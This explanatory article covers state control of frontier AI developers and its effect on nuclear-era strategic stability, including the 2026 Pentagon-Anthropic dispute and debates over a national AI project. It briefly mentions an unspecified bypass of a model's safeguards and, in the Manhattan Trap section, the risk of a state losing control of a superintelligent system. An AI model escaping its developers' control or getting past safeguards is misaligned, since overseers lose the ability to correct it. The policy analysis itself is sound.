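# Government-controlled frontier AI development and its effects on strategic stability

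## Strategic stability and the basic terms

Government-controlled frontier AI development is research on the most capable AI systems that is directed by a state rather than a private company. Its effect on international security depends on how state control of that research changes relations between nuclear powers. A nuclear-armed state that thinks it is falling behind a rival has options, some of them violent, that a company losing business to a competitor does not.

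Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Nationalization means that a state takes ownership of an AI developer or its systems. Under soft nationalization, ownership stays private, but the state controls the developer's decisions through rules, contracts, security powers or access to chips.

Private money still pays for most AI development in the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024. Segal writes that Chinese firms and the state do not always want the same things, but that the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy. The two countries matter most because they have most of the world's computing capacity in AI chip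 clusters, with about 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025.

By December 2026 frontier systems work as agents that write software and play a central part in engineering their own successors, a development that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as arguably the early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Since 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general, so the words in an official American text may mean something much more ordinary.)

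### What stability means

Nuclear strategists took the word "stability" from elementary physics in the late 1950s, as the economist Thomas Schelling recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*. In physics, an equilibrium is stable if it recovers after a disturbance. The strategists applied the word to mutual deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation.

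The term has since taken on broader meanings. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three uses distinguished by the American arms negotiator Edward Warner. In the narrowest, strategic stability means that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader use covers any absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest covers peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Washington and Moscow chose a narrow meaning in a joint statement of June 1990, defining strategic stability as the lack of incentives to conduct a nuclear strike (Troitskiy, 2021). A narrow meaning is also the easiest to apply to a new technology, because one can ask whether the technology gives anyone a new reason to attack. In this sense, strategic stability means that rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or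 to engage in an arms race in peacetime.

Crisis stability, one part of strategic stability, means that neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to strike first. Acton ties it to the fear that the other side is about to strike. Arms race stability means that neither side has an incentive to enlarge or improve its forces in peacetime. Acton ties it to a related fear, that an opponent could gain by striking first in some future crisis.

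In his historical cases, states acted on the fear over periods ranging from hours to years. When two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American East Coast in August 1978, the United States took hours or days to raise the alert level at five bomber bases and then disperse aircraft from them. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's crisis over Berlin. The news helped persuade him, within months, to send missiles to Cuba. Over years, every nuclear-armed state has acquired mobile missiles or missile submarines, presumably in large part because they are hard to hit.

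Critics have long objected that wars start for political reasons, not because of where missiles are deployed. Acton accepts this and claims only that, once relations have broken down for whatever reason, it is better if nobody feels pushed to fire out of fear that the other will fire first. Similarly, if AI worsens these incentives, it makes a crisis more dangerous without making one likely. Much of the Chinese literature that Acton surveyed treats balance and symmetry as part of strategic stability, and so doubts that the concept applies directly to China's unequal relationship with the United States.

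### The ability to strike back

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. American planners at first assumed that a large arsenal would provide it. In the early 1950s a team under Albert Wohlstetter at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, studied how American bombers would fare in a Soviet attack. The war plan sent the bombers to overseas bases to refuel and load their bombs. Many of those bases were within Soviet range, and the aircraft stood close together beside the fuel tanks. Wohlstetter estimated, according to Gerson's history in Colby and Gerson, that an attack with 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each would destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent to the bases. The United States had 1,169 atomic weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had about 120, but this advantage did not guarantee that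 the United States could retaliate.

Until it could protect its bombers, the United States planned to launch them once it had sufficient warning of a Soviet attack. Each side's safety therefore depended on reading the other's preparations quickly and correctly, which is the opposite of crisis stability. The lasting remedy was to put missiles in hardened silos and in submarines.

Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that when either side can destroy the other, the balance is stable only if both can do so no matter who strikes first. He also showed that fewer weapons need not mean more safety. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If the country owns 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a little over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it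 owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. An arms build-up can therefore strengthen crisis stability if the new weapons are hard to destroy and do little to threaten the other side's.

### Two reasons why peaceful states may still fight

Most weapons do threaten the other side's forces. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the resulting problem, the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, thought this did not threaten Germany, because no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin, whereas a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion. But the Germans knew that the British fleet could also seize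 their colonies and stop their trade in any dispute.

In Jervis's analysis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on how much a state would lose if it showed restraint and its rival did not. Americans disagreed about this when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe. Arguments about an AI race also depend on how dangerous a rival's lead would be. If a government can tolerate a rival's lead of some months, it can wait to see what the rival does.

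The commitment problem is harder to solve. It arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins from the puzzle that war is costly, so some peaceful bargain should always leave both sides better off. The bargain may still fail because no court or police force can make states keep it. On Fearon's account, a declining state may then attack, even without fearing a later invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

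Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders saw Russian military power growing and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, where its gains would endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but nobody could have held it to that promise ten years later. This reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down.

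A first-strike advantage also creates a commitment problem. Suppose that each of two states would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war if it attacked and a 30 percent chance if it defended, and that fighting would do each of them damage equal to 15 percent of the value of what is in dispute. Each would then need at least 55 percent of the stakes to prefer peace to a surprise attack, so no division could satisfy both. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare. More often, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable bargains and so makes other obstacles to peace worse. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive war of this kind and in preventive war.

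Openness helps much more with a security dilemma than with a commitment problem. A state can ease a security dilemma by showing its rival that its weapons are defensive. The commitment problem remains even in Fearon's model, where states already understand each other's motives perfectly. The rising state can help by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their neighbours make compensating gains.

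The extreme case of a power shift is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Some writers expect that the first state to reach superintelligence would gain such an advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to that prospect and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state reaches superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues are more guarded, noting that espionage might make any lead short-lived and that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they would not be tempted to attack.

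### When striking first pays

Schelling explains the fear of surprise attack with the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, perhaps out of the same fear.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, put a threshold on this danger, which he called the "critical risk". In a simple version, peace costs nothing. A government that strikes first loses L1, because some enemy weapons survive and come back at it. A government that suffers the first blow loses L2, which is usually more. If the government believes that the chance of an enemy attack is q, waiting costs it q × L2 on average, while striking costs L1 for certain. Striking therefore pays when

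q > L1 / L2.

Suppose a government would lose 80 by striking first and 100 by being attacked. Striking first lowers its expected loss only if the chance of an attack is above 80 percent. If better targeting destroys more of the enemy's weapons on the ground and cuts the first striker's loss to 40, that threshold falls to 40 percent. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50 percent would have waited before, since an expected loss of 50 is better than a certain loss of 80. With the new targeting it would strike, even though the enemy has done nothing.

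Better targeting on one side also lowers the other side's threshold for striking first, because the other side would lose more if it waited and was struck first. If that loss rises from 100 to 160 while its loss from striking first stays at 80, its threshold drops from 80 percent to 50 percent. Ellsberg's example was the proposal to place unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The missiles would have added much to an American first strike but almost nothing to retaliation, because the Soviet Union could have destroyed them without warning. They would therefore have lowered both governments' thresholds.

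If a government expects to lose 20 even without a war, because a rival is about to overtake it permanently, one subtracts 20 from both losses before dividing. Losses of 40 and 100 then give 20/80, a threshold of 25 percent instead of 40. A commitment problem that develops over years can therefore make a given crisis more dangerous.

Mutual fear does not automatically feed on itself, however. Schelling tried to model such a spiral and found that it does not occur between two calculating players who know each other's odds of attacking irrationally. In his example, both wait if there is a 20 percent chance of irrational attack on each side, and both attack at once if the chance on one side is 80 percent. Fear builds gradually only if the players are nervous or their warning systems make mistakes. A government that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence of an incoming attack. This makes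 it more likely to launch on a false alarm, which gives its rival reason to accept weaker evidence too.

Nobody can measure these losses or beliefs precisely, and a government is not a single calculating mind. Ellsberg called his scheme at most "a machine for asking useful questions". It is good for working out the direction of a change's effect.

### Where state control of AI comes in

State control could strengthen or weaken strategic stability in several ways. A government that concentrates chips and researchers in one project might bring a large lead closer, and so make its rival expect to concede more to keep the peace. AI that helped armed forces find submarines and mobile missiles would lower the loss from striking first and raise the loss from waiting, though Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat it. Once a laboratory belongs to the state, a rival may see more reason to sabotage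 it, and the state may treat the sabotage as the start of a war. Automated military and cyber systems that react to each other within seconds would leave less time to discover a false alarm. AI advisers could make a leader's estimate of the chance of attack more or less accurate. Weapons that fire without human approval would add some chance of an attack that nobody ordered. Secrecy around a state project would leave rivals guessing at its strength, while inspections and direct talks between governments could reduce their fears of attack.

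## How the United States and China gain control over AI developers

A government can control much of what an AI developer does without owning any of it. It can require the developer to disclose what it is training, delay a release, become a customer too important to refuse, or steer other customers away from it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from around June 2026, places such powers on a scale from reporting duties to outright seizure. It forecasts that US government control will grow gradually. Officials would first learn what companies are building, then gain a say over releases, then form close partnerships with the companies in defence and intelligence work. They would take ownership only if all of that failed or a crisis struck.

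| Step | Main tools | What the state can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of what developers are building | Reporting rules, model testing, registration | Which training runs, chip clusters and test results companies must disclose |
| A say over release | Early access, licences, export controls, limits on who may use a model | When a model comes out, for whom, and with which safeguards |
| Integration with defence and intelligence work | Procurement, security clearances, classification, the Defense Production Act | What a model may do for the state, who may work on it, and whose orders come first |
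| Ownership | Shareholdings, purchase, seizure | Potentially everything, if the holding is large enough to bring control |

US presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to collect information from companies and to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Export controls let officials decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, and since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the best chips out of China. Classification lets officials decide who may learn what a model can do.

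A state does not have to take these steps in order. By 2026, American defence and intelligence agencies were using frontier models in classified work, but the government's influence over model releases still depended largely on the companies' consent.

### Reporting rules and the Genesis Mission

In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters with the government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, then began work on rules for regular reporting. These measures gave officials information but no power to stop a release. According to the Cairo Review essay, the measures nevertheless reflect a lasting principle that the state has a special right to examine large models and clusters because they affect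 national security.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his officials have since relied mainly on agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Microsoft have accepted voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The department removed its page about xAI, Google and Microsoft soon after posting it, which suggests the policy was unsettled.

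The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, funds the use of AI in science, though it sounds like the start of a state AI project. In October 2026, the Department of Energy reported twelve new second-phase awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each, and the first year's portfolio reached 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). One team, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will simulate a fusion device. Another, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, will develop AI that designs and runs particle accelerators.

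The awards bring national laboratories, universities and companies together to work on what the department calls "Super Intelligence", but they don't give officials any control over what a frontier developer trains or releases.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A much more direct attempt at control began as a disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

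Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with Americans' data when they wrote the surveillance laws. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

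On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. The label would treat Claude as a danger to national security, whereas the Act would treat it as essential.

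Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove its products. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers described a narrower ban in court, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and, in some cases, to write Pentagon software.

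Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost all its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, which would be unusual if it suspected the company of sabotage. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

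The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines a supply chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic meant well. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour anew in each version, and the Pentagon cannot use an old version indefinitely. The majority found this enough of a risk that the company might "manipulate" the product and deny the Pentagon its use.

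Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to meet the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Her warning follows from the majority's reasoning, because every developer trains the next version of its model and could in principle make it refuse some military task. Thayer (2026) presents the opposing case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier on which missions depend should not keep control over lawful military uses.

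The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". If other judges reason the same way, the US government's power over developers will grow in wartime, when rivals are most nervous about it.

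Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime, although Lin has set aside the other designation.

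Exclusion can seriously harm a developer and serve as a warning to competitors, but it leaves the Pentagon without the model. The Defense Production Act would instead have forced Anthropic to supply it. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but did not, so neither court had to decide whether it can make a developer drop its limits.

### Mythos, early access and Fable 5

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, other officials wanted Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos. Anthropic says Mythos does better than humans on some cybersecurity tasks. The company therefore withheld it from the public and gave it to a small group of technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

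According to an essay in The Cairo Review, reports in early June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for later offensive operations. The essay also describes Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, which is the Pentagon's electronic espionage agency. If the reports are right, one part of the Pentagon was relying on Anthropic while another was removing its products as a security risk.

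Anthropic's caution also strengthened the case for state involvement. Once a company concedes that a model is too dangerous to sell to everyone, officials can reasonably ask why the company alone should decide who gets it.

On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting of new AI models. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The revised order cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

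*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, explains how the review works. Officials develop classified tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask them whether its model meets the threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. By its terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before release.

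The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury and the NSA among the agencies with 60 days to act. The NSA, an intelligence service, therefore has a role in a system for testing models that it may want to use. The administration completed the framework in August, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the White House did not release the text at the time, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much freedom companies have under the framework.

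AI developers in the United States may have less choice about cooperating with the government than the word "voluntary" suggests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the order's 30-day period. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and regular consultation before major launches. These companies also need the government's help with chips, power and permits, which gives them good reason to stay on friendly terms with it.

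Officials went further with Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public. They temporarily restricted access because they believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. According to public reporting that the essay draws on, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, had alerted them. The government gave no evidence or specifics, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions.

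Nobody had settled who had the authority to make this decision. Amazon, Anthropic, the intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised, and many details remain secret or in dispute. The episode suggests that American officials can interrupt a release in practice, but it provides much less evidence about what they could lawfully do to a developer that resisted. The essay predicts that such disputes will increase government control faster than legislation will, because each one exposes a gap that officials then want to fill.

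### Talk of equity stakes

Public discussion of government ownership began in the same weeks. In early June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Within days Trump confirmed that officials were considering stakes in leading developers (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under that plan, OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which might pay a dividend to American households. OpenAI had proposed a similar idea in April, which it called a "Public Wealth Fund".

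In July 2026, reports emerged that OpenAI could give the US government a 5 percent stake in the company (Deutscher, 2026). Altman reportedly wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 percent as well (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

The administration already owned 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, and in May it had agreed to take shares in nine quantum computing companies, including the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, in return for grants. Yet Trump remained noncommittal about taking shares in AI developers. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) summarises an interview published on October 1 in which he ruled out nationalising them but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares instead.

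A 5 percent stake would ordinarily carry few votes, and the reported plans are mainly about sharing profits. They would not by themselves let officials delay a model or direct its use. Officials restricted Fable 5 without owning any shares in Anthropic. A government that paid households from AI profits might even become more reluctant to delay a lucrative release. Sanders's proposal would change much more, because owning half the shares could bring control of the company.

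### State steering in China

The Chinese state began with far more leverage over private companies than the US government had, so it has less need to own them. The Cairo Review essay uses the term "state steering" for China's practice of directing private AI firms through plans, licences, procurement and party channels.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that want to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators can therefore delay a launch as part of an ordinary procedure. They can also use cybersecurity reviews and data rules to demand changes.

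State-owned computing also gives the Chinese government influence over AI developers. The agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies has urged them to invest more in computing power and to support open-source work. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes government purchases of computing services, the leasing of compute, and a national system to monitor and dispatch it. The plan also covers evaluating models and managing risks throughout a system's life. American export controls probably strengthen the government's influence, because a laboratory that cannot buy all the chips it wants has a strong reason to please whoever allocates computing time.

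Procurement and partnerships with state companies bring private laboratories into national projects, and officials can set standards that every participating firm must meet. Through Party channels and "administrative guidance" (informal instructions from officials), the state can change what a company does without a published order or a court case.

Chinese policy is more cautious towards researchers and investors. The documents the essay discusses stress better pay, recruiting talent and easier movement between companies and research institutes, evidently because their drafters worry about losing good people. Beijing also worries about foreign investment, because it might lose control of a laboratory with foreign owners or offshore computing.

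Beijing may avoid formally seizing AI developers, mainly because it depends on private talent. China's leading laboratories need elite engineers, commercial customers, contact with open research networks and some freedom to experiment. If officials took one over, its best researchers might leave and the rest might spend their time satisfying bureaucrats. The laboratory could then fall behind even with privileged access to state computing. China's policy is also to spread AI through industry, services and government, which a single state laboratory would struggle to do. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed the place of private firms in the Chinese system.

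The essay reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been deeply involved in military work, but it reports no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have. This finding calls for some caution, because much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's military work comes from court records and a free press, and China has no equivalent.

Several developments could still lead Beijing to take harder measures:

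- One laboratory or model becomes indispensable, and its owners resist guidance on military, security or social questions.
- A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, biological threat or political disturbance.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten China's access to computing.
- An American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold of capability while China still depends on firms whose incentives differ from the state's.
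- Leading laboratories come to rely on offshore clusters, foreign cloud services or foreign capital to a degree that Beijing finds unacceptable.

The essay suggests that an American breakthrough may be the most important of these. Even then, it predicts that Chinese officials would begin with stricter licences, compulsory government access, a stronger party presence inside firms and direct orders. They would formally seize a company only if these measures failed or a vital firm became impossible to manage.

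### Who can delay, change or commandeer a model

China can delay developers more easily than the United States can, because its regulators can leave a registration pending. American officials can ask for up to 30 days under the June order. The Fable 5 restriction shows that they may go further when something alarms them, but then the developer, its cloud provider and possibly a judge have some influence over the outcome.

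Chinese regulators can also change a model or its terms of use more easily, because they can make the changes a condition of registration. American agencies usually have to bargain. They obtained special versions of Claude for national security work, but Hegseth could not make Anthropic delete two restrictions, even by threatening to exclude the company. Other developers may be more willing to comply after seeing the cost. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's request for a stay included evidence that customers could cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

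The US government would have to use the Defense Production Act in a new way or get new powers from Congress to commandeer a model, and the company could challenge either in court. The Chinese government could probably do it by instructing the company directly, and the company would have little hope of stopping it in court. In both countries, the government would get only the model's existing weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and would still depend on researchers who may not want to work for it to develop the next model.

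The Cairo Review essay warns that China may direct its AI laboratories so heavily that it gradually stifles them, while the United States may leave its own laboratories alone until a crisis forces a hasty and legally doubtful intervention. Each government also tends to mistake the other's partial controls for a full military project.

### What could lead to a full takeover

When researchers set out the idea of soft nationalization in 2024, they argued against the popular comparison between government control of AI and the Manhattan Project, because frontier AI already had more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of people working in it. They expected American officials to use many smaller measures and to add to them as security worries grew. Officials might monitor a laboratory's daily operations, vet its customers, restrict its use of compute, or control which of its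 staff could work for foreign rivals. The researchers saw a complete takeover as a last resort, since some combination of these measures would almost always meet the government's security needs.

A US government takeover of AI developers would face considerable practical obstacles. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their strategies around AI, so officials could not easily separate an AI laboratory from the rest of the business. A project that also took over the chip supply would need to include Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion. The Cairo Review adds disputes over compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust law and the constitution, few of which a government could resolve quickly. A president might also need authority from Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills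 during the Korean War without it.

Critics of the soft nationalization account reply that such obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as a normal technology. A government that came to believe superintelligence was near and extremely dangerous would probably find the money and pass the laws. Defenders answer that ownership might still add little to the control officials already had. They also expect politicians' concern to build over several years, with officials trying milder measures first.

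The essay names four developments that could move Washington towards taking over the laboratories, or at least integrating with them much more deeply. A model might cross a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, strategic planning or autonomous research. Officials might learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability. The armed forces might come to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting or warning of attack. Or China might achieve a breakthrough, perhaps by pairing frontier models with its military systems. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

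So far, the events of 2026 fit the soft nationalization account well. The US government gained early access to models and restricted one of them without buying or seizing a company. The account is less convincing where a government badly needs a model and its developer refuses to cooperate. In February, Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of them all, he could not have said so, and the argument for compulsion would have been much stronger. Resistance from an indispensable laboratory is also one of the conditions under which the Chinese government might turn to harder measures. Either government is therefore most likely to take over a laboratory when the laboratory has a large lead, which is also when the rival government has most to fear from it.

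## How a government AI project would change the race

No government has yet merged its country's leading AI laboratories into a single project. The idea entered official American debate in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

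The 2026 measures gave Washington some influence over releases and military uses, but the companies still compete for chips, staff and customers. A central project would end much of that competition. Most of the disagreement about the idea is over whether it would calm the competition with China.

### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument about a government AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the AI labs, the cloud companies and the state, in which the researchers would not have to become government employees. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions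 of dollars for chips and power.

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the theft of model weights, which would give a state the model without the cost of developing it. He thinks no private company could prevent this if Chinese intelligence made theft its top priority. He argues that protection would require strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres, which only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) agrees about the danger and says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories, but it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

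With the weights secure, the project would pool the West's chips and best scientists to build a clear lead. It could then use part of that lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months if test results looked worrying. A company that did this alone might fall behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner also argues that superintelligence will be a weapon, and that a democracy should not let a chief executive control it, just as it would not let one control nuclear weapons. He admits he is not confident that a government would handle the job well.

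*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premise that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and argues that this premise makes a race extremely dangerous. If a system could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the state that built the system lost control of it, that state would be in as much danger as its enemies. The few people who commanded the system could also overpower their own country. This criticism applies only to people who believe in the decisive advantage, but those who doubt it have much less reason to want a crash project, as well as less to fear from a race.

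### A civilian case for public ownership

Some people favour public ownership for reasons other than winning a race. Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially. They think the companies could fail because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while competitors give away similar ones.

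One proposal for government control would divide each AI company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the data centres would operate like a public water or electricity utility. The new agencies would try to make AI useful to the public and give up the goal of replacing people with AGI. They would also save money and energy by not training several rival models at ever larger scales. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

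Public ownership of this kind would probably slow the United States in the race. It would also end the very high salaries some AI researchers earn, and Schneier and Sanders accept that some staff would leave. But a foreign government could not easily tell whether the laboratories would remain civilian, because a later president could direct them to military work without negotiating a contract.

### Would a central project be faster?

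Pooling chips should speed up development, since one project could run larger experiments than several competitors can run separately. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that this could nevertheless reduce racing, because a country with a larger lead can slow down later without falling behind.

Several things could cancel out the gain. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. China might also respond by centralising its own development, in which case the American lead could stay the same or shrink.

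Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that government control would hurt innovation. Officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, whereas in a market many firms try different things and the failures drop out. He objects to government equity stakes on the same grounds as full ownership, and prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

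The Manhattan Project gives only limited reason to expect a government AI project to move quickly. Aschenbrenner recalls that American officials at first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. Fermi's colleague Leo Szilard thought the authorities' slowness delayed the work by at least a year. The wartime project also had no large private industry to disrupt. If a government takeover of AI scared off private investors, Congress would have to replace their money.

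A government project could speed up or slow down American AI development. It would probably speed up Chinese development, because announcing it would help anyone in Beijing who wanted a similar project to argue for one. Forethought expects that, on balance, centralising American development would intensify the race between the two countries.

### Secrecy and the theft of weights

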